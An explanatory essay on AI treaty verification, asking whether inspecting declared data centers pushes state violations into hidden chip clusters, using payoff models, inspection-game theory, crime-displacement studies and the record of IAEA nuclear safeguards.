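# Whether monitoring declared AI data centers drives treaty violations into hidden compute clusters

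## Declared and undeclared computing under an AI treaty

Several research groups have drafted treaties under which states would limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of the drafts do this by regulating computing power. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, run for weeks or months on specialized chips in data centers that inspectors can visit. Each government would report its large data centers and open them to monitoring. A government that wanted to cheat could run forbidden work inside the reported data centers or assemble chips at a hidden site. If monitoring makes the reported data centers unusable for cheating, the government may move the work to a hidden site. Monitoring would then deter violations only to the extent that hidden sites are expensive and likely to be discovered.

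No such treaty is in force as of early December 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did plan a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two leaders have since agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement from the talks includes this. The UN secretary-general has asked states only to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

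### What a treaty would limit

People who draft AI treaties would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computing went into it. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so drafters use the amount of computing as a proxy. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward such AI. The draft is strict, and its articles are specific enough to show where cheating could happen.

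A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip or cluster by its FLOP per second, and the two relate as distance does to speed. A treaty can cap either. Total FLOP is closer to what the drafters care about because it tracks the model that training produces, but FLOP per second is easier to inspect because inspectors can work it out by counting the chips in a building.

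Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is rated by Scher and colleagues at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of other chips counts as the number of H100s that would match its speed. Size can also be measured by electric power, which is useful to outside observers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of eight thousand American homes. This works out to about a kilowatt per chip, including the chip's share of the server. A cluster built from newer chips draws less power for the same rated size because they do more operations per watt.

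The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and runs below 10^22 need no approval. A separate cap of 10^23 covers further training of models that existed before the treaty, because the weights (learned numbers) of many such models are already public and no government can recall them. Operations at lower precision count in full, so a developer gains no room under the caps by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

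These caps are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set higher limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would require a license from 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27. The last two also cap a cluster's speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The training run limit therefore varies by a factor of a thousand across the drafts, and the size a hidden cluster must reach to be useful to a violator varies with it.

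Scher and colleagues set their limit on clusters far lower. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power would have to sit in a facility that the government has reported. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Dividing the two FLOP thresholds by the rated speed of a cluster shows why a limit this small goes together with a ban at 10^24:

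| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These times assume that every chip runs at its rated speed. Real training reaches perhaps half that speed (Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate costs), so the waits roughly double. Someone with 16 unreported H100s would need about four years to complete a forbidden run. To stop people from linking several small sets, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. It also limits the combined memory of an unreported set to that of 16 H100s.

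The thresholds would need lowering over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of algorithmic improvements cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. After three years, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP of training would take about 4 × 10^22, which 16 H100s at full speed could finish in a month. This is the main reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods, a provision that Scher and colleagues call controversial. Without that restriction, or with patchy compliance, a hidden cluster of fixed size could train more capable models every year.

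### Why inspectors would count chips

AI chips are easier to account for than other inputs to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, considers tracking electricity or algorithms instead. Electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to explain the consumption of factories and hospitals as well as data centers. Algorithms and data are hard to track because they take up almost no space. AI chips are specialized and bulky by comparison, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

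AI chips come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. A coalition with inspectors at these companies could follow new chips from the factory to the data center, but it would have to establish afterward who owned the chips sold before the treaty and where they were.

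The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all its existing clusters above the 16-chip limit, move them into facilities that it has reported to the coalition's technical body, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so a government can't explain missing chips by simply claiming that it scrapped them.

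A declared site is a data center on this register that is open to monitoring. A hidden cluster is a set of chips run together at one or more unregistered sites that are meant to stay unknown. The minimum size of a hidden cluster depends on the treaty under discussion. Under the MIRI draft, 17 H100s would qualify. Baker and colleagues consider only what they call large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they suggest that governments might set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips. Their conclusion that states could eventually verify compliance therefore applies to clusters more than a hundred times larger than the smallest ones that Scher and colleagues want to find.

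### Known clusters and unknown ones

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four subgoals. For computing that a government has declared, inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the declared work (subgoal 1A) and that this work obeys the rules (1B). For undeclared computing, they have to confirm that known clusters did no large jobs beyond the declared ones (2A) and that no large undeclared clusters exist (2B). If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. In practice, inspectors' confidence in each claim will be a matter of degree.

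Suppose a company operates a declared site with 10,000 H100s under the MIRI draft. If it reports a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP but carries out one of 3 × 10^24, it has made a false declaration, which inspectors should detect under subgoal 1A. If the report is accurate but the company used a training method that the coalition has not approved, the violation falls under 1B. If the company carries out a forbidden run on chips that its logs show as idle and leaves the run out of its reports, the violation falls under 2A. If it ships 2,000 of the chips to an unregistered warehouse, the violation falls under 2B.

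Inspectors can use different tools for 2A and 2B. With 2A, they know where the chips are and need to learn what the chips have been used for, so they can attach power meters and network taps or rely on security features inside the chips. With 2B, they can't attach anything until someone has found the cluster. Baker and colleagues include in 2B an undeclared cluster that shares a building with declared ones, and also a large number of scattered chips controlled by a single owner. They warn that a violator could combine a little unreported time on known clusters with a modest hidden cluster and reach a forbidden total without either part counting as "large". To prevent this, they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the amount that the treaty as a whole is meant to catch.

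Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the same territory by where the chips come from. Their starting principle is that any computing capacity large enough to break the treaty must be under control. That leaves three problems for the coalition:

- escape from control, when someone uses chips in a monitored facility to break the treaty;
- uncontrolled acquisition, when newly made chips never reach a monitored facility;
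- hidden capacity, when chips that already existed at the start of the treaty stay out of sight.

Unlike Baker and colleagues' 2B, the division separates two sources of hidden clusters that call for different remedies. Control of the supply chain can stop uncontrolled acquisition but does nothing about chips that are already in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the coalition tracks every new chip, it needs to search for hidden capacity only once, when the treaty begins, since the hidden stock cannot grow afterward. That holds only while the tracking is close to perfect. If a few shipments kept going missing, the coalition would have to keep searching, and the search would be harder when the clusters are small. When Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals into these categories, they found more attention to escape from control than to the other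 two problems.

The two schemes overlap as follows:

| What the violator does | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports a run at a declared site, or reports one that breaks the rules | 1A or 1B | Escape from control |
| Runs an unreported job on a declared cluster | 2A | Escape from control |
| Keeps newly made chips from reaching a declared site | 2B | Uncontrolled acquisition |
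| Never registers chips that it owned before the treaty | 2B | Hidden capacity |
| Moves chips out of a declared site to an unknown one | 2B | No category of its own |

Misuse of declared compute is any prohibited work, secret or open, on chips at a declared site. Diversion is moving chips from a declared site or from the supply chain to a place unknown to inspectors. The last row of the table is important because a violator who gives up on misusing a declared site may already own all the chips that a hidden cluster needs, and the register is then the main obstacle to moving them.

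Both schemes deal mainly with secret cheating. A government could also expel the inspectors, or leave the treaty, and train openly on the chips at its declared sites. Arms-control writers call this breakout, and they use sneak-out for cheating at secret sites while appearing to comply. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft leaves breakout fairly quick because it lets existing chips survive. If the parties scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for breakout. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using present-day AI, and they rely on a small number of large declared sites being easy to monitor and, as a last resort, to disable.

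## The displacement argument and its arithmetic

The displacement argument is about how a government that wants to break an AI treaty would choose between misusing declared compute and building a hidden cluster. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The violator picks the way of cheating with the best expected result.
2. Tight monitoring makes misuse of declared compute a worse bet than a hidden cluster.
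3. A hidden cluster is still worth building, even allowing for its cost and the risk of discovery.
4. So further monitoring of declared sites adds no deterrence.

The conclusion follows from the premises if monitoring declared sites does not make hiding harder. In that case, a second camera at a declared data center has no effect on a government that has already decided not to cheat there.

The displacement argument has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version says that monitoring declared sites is wasted effort because violators will move to hidden clusters. The moderate version accepts that monitoring helps, but only up to a limit. However good inspections of declared sites are, they can't reduce a violator's expected payoff below what it would expect from hiding.

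Koopmanschap and Barten come close to the moderate version. They write that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show", but they don't conclude that the monitoring is pointless. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as treaty thresholds drop. They still want work to continue on all three of their control problems, partly because progress may be harder in research on finding hidden sites.

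### What each way of cheating is worth

A simple model of the violator's choice needs four quantities:

- B, the benefit of completing the violation;
- L, the loss that other parties inflict if they catch the violator;
- c, the cost of the attempt, which for a hidden cluster includes the concealment cost;
- p, the detection probability.

The violator pays c whatever happens. With probability p, the other parties find the violation in time, stop it and punish the violator, who loses L. Otherwise the violator finishes the project and gains B. The expected value of a path is therefore

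value = (1 − p)B − pL − c

Compliance counts as zero, so the treaty deters a path when this value is zero or less. Rearranging gives the detection probability that deterrence requires:

p ≥ (B − c) / (B + L)

The numerator is the gain from cheating undetected. The denominator is the difference between the payoffs from succeeding and from being caught. A more expensive path can be deterred with a lower probability of detection, and a heavier penalty lowers the required probability on every path.

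The model treats the violator as a single decision maker who cares only about average outcomes. It also leaves out harm to the rest of the world, which may be large even when the violator gains little.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and only their relative sizes matter. Let the benefit be 100 and the penalty 200 on both paths. Misusing declared compute costs 2, because the chips are already installed and running. A hidden cluster costs 30 and has a detection probability of 0.15. Hiding is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 − 30, or 25. The value of misuse depends on how closely inspectors watch the declared sites:

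| Detection probability at declared sites | Value of misuse | Value of hiding | Violator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 25 | Misuse |
| 0.10 | 68 | 25 | Misuse |
| 0.20 | 38 | 25 | Misuse |
| 0.30 | 8 | 25 | Hide |
| 0.50 | −52 | 25 | Hide |
| 0.90 | −172 | 25 | Hide |

The two values are equal when the probability of detection at declared sites reaches 0.243. Monitoring up to that point lowers the violator's best available result from 98 to 25. Raising detection at declared sites further, even to certainty, leaves it at 25. In this example, then, the strong version is right only about inspectors added after that point. The treaty would still need the earlier inspectors even if nobody were cheating at declared sites, because without them misuse there would be worth 98 again.

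When monitoring is just below the switching point, the other parties catch the violator in time in about 24% of cases, but just above it the violator hides and they catch it in only 15%. Slightly better monitoring therefore raises the chance of a completed violation from 76% to 85%. This is worse than the strong version predicts, unless the hidden project is smaller or slower than the one it replaced.

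To deter hiding, the treaty's members could change any one of the four quantities:

- raise the detection probability of a hidden cluster from 0.15 to 0.233;
- raise its cost from 30 to 55;
- bring the benefit down from 100 to below about 71;
- raise the penalty from 200 to about 367.

Detection depends on intelligence work, and cost depends partly on how hard it is to get chips. The benefit is the hardest of the four to control, but it need not be high. A government that fears what the forbidden AI might do would see little value in building it.

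Deterring the use of hidden clusters is not enough to prevent violations, though. Suppose better intelligence raises the probability of detecting hidden clusters to 0.25, so that hiding is worth −5. If the probability of detecting misuse at declared data centers is 0.30, misuse is still worth 8, and the violator goes back to those data centers. Deterring misuse takes a detection probability of 0.327, compared with 0.233 for deterring hiding, because misuse costs the violator much less.

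The violator is indifferent between the two paths when the probability of detection at a declared site exceeds the probability at a hidden one by the extra cost of the hidden path divided by B + L. In the example, this gap is 28/300, or about 0.093. If the gap is wider, the violator prefers a hidden cluster, so more monitoring of declared sites adds no deterrence and only a better search for hidden clusters would help. If it is narrower, the violator prefers a declared site, and more monitoring there would help.

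All of this assumes that monitoring declared sites does not affect the hidden path, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. The chip register, for example, also makes diversion harder. Suppose it raises the cost of hiding from 30 to 40 and the probability of detection from 0.15 to 0.20. Hiding would still be worth 15 with only the first change, or 10 with only the second, but both together reduce its value to zero. Monitoring declared sites would then have removed the gain from hiding without anyone looking for a hidden cluster. The register would not affect a violator whose chips were never on it.

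### Late detection, wrong estimates and weak penalties

The detection probability in the formula counts only discoveries made in time for other parties to act. If those parties find a hidden cluster after the forbidden model has been trained, the violator keeps the benefit and faces only the penalty. The violation is then worth B − pL − c, where p is now the probability of late discovery. When p is 0.15, hiding is worth 40 instead of 25. Deterring it would require a late-discovery probability of 0.35, compared with 0.49 for misuse at declared sites.

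Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model. He wants checks during training, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on the size of the cluster. At realistic speeds, 1,000 H100s reach the MIRI draft's limit on training in about three and a half weeks, and 10,000 reach it in little more than two days. Inspectors who take a month to find and confirm a violation would be too late in both cases, though with the smaller cluster they would at least have some time while it is being assembled.

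Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty detecting violations early enough to leave time for a response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines its objective as timely detection of diverted material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, noted that the IAEA estimated a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but its goal for detecting the loss of such material was one month. Cochran argued that both periods were too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

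A potential violator also acts on its own estimate of the detection probability, which may be wrong. Suppose the true figure for a hidden cluster is 0.30 and the government thinks it is 0.15. It goes ahead because it expects to gain 25, but its true expected result is a loss of 20. The treaty has failed to deter a government that would have been better off complying. If the true figure is 0.15 and the government thinks it is 0.25, it complies, although it could have expected to gain by cheating. A secret ability to find hidden clusters therefore deters no one until potential violators suspect that it exists, though it may still help to stop a project already under way.

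In this model, uncertainty alone doesn't deter a violator. One who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25 gets the same expected value, 25, as one who is sure it is 0.15. Uncertainty helps the treaty only if the violator dislikes risk or tends to assume the worst. It is hard to say which way real governments would err. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that published research does not reflect, so a careful violator would have reason to distrust the published estimates. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes in a footnote that experts scrutinize important verification systems closely enough for governments to recognize a weak one.

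Penalties raise a similar problem of belief. The L in the formula is the loss the violator expects, and other governments may be unwilling to impose the one they threatened. If the violator sees only a one-in-four chance that they will follow through, the penalty of 200 counts as 50. The table shows what this does to the example, along with the effect of late detection:

| Assumption | Value of hiding at p = 0.15 | Detection needed to deter hiding | Detection needed to deter misuse |
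|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in time, full penalty | 25 | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| Late detection, full penalty | 40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Detection in time, one-in-four chance of penalty | 47.5 | 0.467 | 0.653 |
| Detection in time, no penalty | 55 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Late detection, no penalty | 70 | Impossible | Impossible |

Without a penalty, detection can only stop the project, so deterring a violation requires a very high probability of detection. If detection also comes late, even certain detection deters no one, and the only deterrent left is the cost of cheating.

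A weak penalty also reduces the need to hide. Breakout, or open violation, is certain to be detected, but the violator keeps the benefit if it succeeds before others can respond. With the full penalty, breakout is worth 100 − 200 − 2, or −102. With the one-in-four penalty, it is worth 48, slightly more than the 47.5 from hiding. The displacement argument therefore assumes that other governments would respond seriously to open cheating, since otherwise a violator would have no reason to pay for concealment.

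Published work on AI verification contains fairly little about this response. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Daley calls for graduated consequences agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Milder penalties may be more believable because they are less burdensome to impose. In the model, a guaranteed penalty of 60 deters better than a threatened penalty of 200 that the violator expects to face a quarter of the time.

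### What inspection games add

The payoff formula takes detection probabilities as given. Game theorists have studied how an inspector with limited resources should set these probabilities when the other side can anticipate what it will do. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler began this work in the 1960s. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, traces the original problem to checking for possible violations of arms-control treaties.

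In Dresher's game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods in which a violator could cheat. The violator wants to cheat once and can see when the inspector has come. The smallest case has two months and one visit. The violator gains 1 for cheating successfully and loses 1 for cheating while the inspector is there. If the inspector always came in the first month, the violator would wait and cheat in the second.

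The inspector does best by visiting in the first month with probability one third and otherwise in the second. If the violator cheats in the first month, it succeeds two times in three and otherwise fails, for an average gain of one third. If it waits, it finds one time in three that the inspector has already used the visit, so it can cheat safely for a gain of 1. The other two times, it sees that the visit is still to come and complies. Its average gain is again one third, so waiting gives it no advantage.

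von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that covers other penalties and any number of periods and visits. With one visit in n periods and a penalty of b for each unit of reward, the violator's expected gain is (n − 1)/(n + b). For one visit a year, counted in months, with a penalty equal to the reward, this comes to 11/13, or about 0.85. A penalty ten times the reward reduces it to 0.5. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, because there is always some chance of an unwatched month after the visit.

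Visits displace cheating into months without visits, just as monitoring may displace it into buildings without inspectors. The inspector can counter this by visiting unpredictably, so that no month is known to be safe. A treaty body can do the same at declared sites. Hidden sites are harder because the treaty body has no list of the buildings, whereas Dresher's inspector knows every month in which cheating could occur.

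In von Stengel's version, the violator may cheat several times and keeps the reward from each success even if caught later. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material that together supply enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on whether earlier cheating has succeeded, which helps because the inspector usually does not know this after a month without a visit.

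Dresher's game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so the inspector prefers catching a violation to there being none. Treaty members would rather there were no violations, and Maschler changed the payoffs in 1966 to reflect this. He also introduced what game theorists call inspector leadership, in which the inspector publicly commits to a randomized schedule before the other side chooses, announcing the odds of inspection but keeping the dates secret. Von Stengel shows that the inspected side then complies as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes cheat.

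Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty based a theory of deterrence on this idea in their book *Compliance Quantified*. In the chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996), they start from the observation that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, and ask which inspection strategies produce that behavior. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, later added a critical time, the longest a violation can run before detection comes too late to serve the agreement. For AI treaties, leadership is easy to picture at declared sites, where inspectors could publish their inspection rate so that a potential violator would not have to guess it. Intelligence agencies would find it much harder to announce their odds of finding a hidden cluster without revealing how they search.

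The model most similar to the displacement model comes from nuclear safeguards. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, maps every plausible route by which a state could obtain weapons material. Each step can be diversion from declared facilities, misuse of those facilities, undeclared imports or work in clandestine plants. Experts grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost. The easiest route has a value of 1, and a route with twice the total difficulty has a value of 0.5. The state's expected payoff from a route is the route's value times the chance of escaping detection, minus a penalty times the chance of detection.

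Their formula is nearly the same as the one for AI, but difficulty shrinks the benefit instead of being subtracted from it. With a penalty of 2, deterrence requires a 33% detection probability on the easiest route and 20% on a route twice as difficult. In the model, small risks also accumulate along a route. A hidden cluster might require four steps, such as getting chips, preparing a building, supplying power and hiring staff. If each step had an independent 7% chance of exposing the project, the overall detection probability would be 25%, enough to deter hiding in the invented example. Real steps are rarely independent, since a government that is good at concealing one is likely to be good at concealing the rest.

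Listner and colleagues also allow for false alarms, which make compliance worth less than zero. Suppose an honest government in the AI example faces a 5% chance of a mistaken accusation, with a payoff of −100. Compliance is then worth −5, and the required detection probabilities rise from 0.233 to 0.25 for hiding and from 0.327 to 0.343 for misuse. Baker points out that weak verification also gives governments an additional reason to cheat, because they may want to get ahead of rivals who may already be cheating. Poor detection of hidden clusters could therefore undermine compliance at declared sites too.

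Inspectors with a fixed budget must divide it between known facilities and the search for unknown ones. Listner and colleagues wanted to quantify this choice for nuclear inspections. Detection probabilities are fairly easy to estimate for declared facilities, but they call estimating them for clandestine plants an unsolved problem. The simplest of the four methods they suggest assumes that a full set of measures works as well against undeclared facilities as against declared ones, which would mean 90% detection. They concede that it is hardly possible to validate that number. A budget office that trusts only measurable results will tend to fund inspections of declared facilities, whether or not violations are likely to happen there.

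In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour consider how one inspectorate should divide its effort between two parties. If each additional unit of effort improves detection by less than the one before, the inspectorate should spread its effort over both. If each additional unit improves detection by more, it should concentrate on one party, chosen at random so that neither can assume it won't be inspected. This result applies only loosely to the displacement argument, which concerns a single possible violator with two paths. Each additional unit of effort spent searching for hidden clusters could plausibly improve detection by more than the one before, if scattered clues mean little until analysts have enough of them to compare.

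### Partial displacement and the evidence from crime

The invented example has a single violator, who either moves to a hidden cluster or doesn't. A treaty would apply to many governments, and some would find hiding harder than others. If ten governments had hidden-cluster costs of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the other numbers stayed the same, all ten would misuse their declared compute without monitoring. If the probability of detection at declared data centers rose above 0.327, the five with costs of 50 or less would build hidden clusters and the other five would comply. Monitoring would displace half of the violations and prevent the other half, even with no improvement in finding hidden clusters.

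Violators who do move to hidden clusters may also achieve less. If the hidden cluster is smaller than the declared one, the same training takes longer, which gives other governments more time to find the hidden cluster. Displacement can therefore be common and still leave the treaty's members better off.

Criminologists have data on how often displacement happens. Critics of measures such as better locks, street lighting and redesigned public spaces often objected that offenders would just go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. They looked for displacement and also for its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits: a fall in crime at places or times, or of kinds, that the measure did not target. A summary in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The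 Evidence on Displacement* gives these counts:

| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The review's abstract gives 574 examinations, two more than the rows of this table contain. Using 574 would lower the overall percentages by less than a point. The balance differs between rows. Benefits spread more often than crime moved when researchers looked at changes of place, but displacement was more common when they looked at changes of offense, target, method or time.

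These percentages count findings, and a finding of displacement might involve a few crimes or many. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the results as a general guide. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare amounts, the measures tended to prevent more crime than they moved to other places, so they still helped on balance.

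Two older reviews that the center cites support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In 1993 Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. A year later Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, which suggests that some offenders moved in many of the others.

The center explains the low rates by arguing that offenders move only when the new crime is worth the risk and effort. The third premise of the displacement argument assumes that this condition is met, but for most offenders it isn't. A casual shoplifter will not cross town to find a store with worse security. Many offenders know only a few places and methods, and learning new ones takes time.

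A government considering a secret AI program is unlike a casual shoplifter because it can hire specialists and spend years preparing. The center reports that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to move than opportunists are, and that highly motivated offenders may learn new skills to do so. The crime studies also miss some of the displacement that matters most here. Offenders may move to places where researchers have no data or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, and using a hidden cluster would do both. The 26% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often treaty violators would hide, and the true rate for determined governments could be far higher. The studies are still evidence against assuming that displacement is automatic, and they may describe companies or minor officials tempted by spare computing time better than they describe a national program.

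Diffusion of benefits may carry over better because it depends on what offenders believe. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* identifies two processes behind it: offenders are unsure how far the increased risk extends, and they have an exaggerated sense that the crime no longer repays the effort. A government that saw how thoroughly inspectors accounted for every declared chip might similarly overrate their ability to find undeclared ones. In the example, it would only have to believe that a hidden cluster's detection probability was 0.233 when it was actually 0.15. That mistake might not last, since governments can check it with their own intelligence agencies.

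## The record of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspections grew out of a fear that governments would misuse their declared facilities. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned that nuclear energy programs offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons", according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets its members have such programs, and all but five of them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA has inspected their declared facilities for about fifty years. The governments known to have cheated mostly did so at undeclared sites. Their cases are the closest thing to a real test of the displacement argument, although they cover fewer than ten countries.

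### Breakout and sneak-out

In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, James Acton (2014), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the United States and its partners were concentrating on the less likely danger in their negotiations with Iran. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the US and its partners wanted it to run a few thousand at most. This limit would protect against breakout, in which Iran would turn its declared uranium into bomb material, because fewer centrifuges would slow the process and give other governments longer to respond. Acton expected that if Iran went for a bomb, it would try sneak-out, using a secret, parallel program.

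His main evidence was a list of the six states the IAEA had found in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had secretly done nuclear work they were required to report, and none had openly tried to take declared material while inspectors were watching it.

Acton thought this was a rational choice. If Iran removed even a small amount of enriched uranium from a declared facility, the IAEA would very probably notice, but a secret enrichment plant would be harder to find. He still thought limits on centrifuges were worthwhile, but he would have traded some of them for better ways of finding secret plants. Iran could let inspectors take environmental samples from any publicly accessible place, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feedstock, and interview scientists without government minders. An AI treaty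 could similarly allow looser rules at declared sites in return for wider rights to search.

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) reached a similar judgment nine years earlier. Its chapter on secret programs sets aside covert diversion from declared facilities, because safeguards should detect any significant amount, and open breakout, because the breakout itself would warn other countries. Hidden stocks are the harder problem because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, whose radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters, even without shielding.

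According to Baker, the IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of declared material, roughly what one bomb requires. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it checks enough containers to have a 90% to 95% chance of noticing a diversion. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's standard inspections.

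### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspections of declared nuclear facilities could reveal little about the rest of a country, as the case of Iraq showed. Iraq had accepted a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, the standard arrangement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, and inspectors were visiting the facilities it had declared. By the early 1990s, it had nearly built a weapon at secret facilities. The program came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

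The standard safeguards agreement covered only known facilities, and inspectors had very limited means of following up suspicions about other sites. Baker cites experts who think the negotiators relied on national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, but he warns that these experts offer little evidence for this. Agreements of this kind failed to expose secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

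After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its standard agreement. It requires the state to also report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these locations with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country, although the state may offer a nearby location if it cannot provide access to the one they request.

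Even under the protocol, the IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look, but the protocol gives its inspectors the right to follow up. Baker suggests this right matters even when an agency already knows about a facility, because other governments are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's spies.

No state is known to have built or operated a secret plant for producing nuclear fuel or weapons material while the Additional Protocol was in force there. This is encouraging, but the protocol dates only from the late 1990s and is voluntary. More than half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons have adopted it, but many have not, and a government planning a secret plant has a reason not to sign. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of Cold War intelligence, makes the same point about nonproliferation commitments in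 general.

The IAEA is also slow to clear the states that do sign. For 2021 it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared material or activities.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran bought centrifuge technology in the 1980s and 1990s from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan and kept its enrichment experiments secret. An exiled opposition group revealed the program in August 2002. According to Acton, Iran was by then operating one secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including a large underground plant at Natanz. Parts of the program had stayed hidden for years, but its largest plant was still unfinished.

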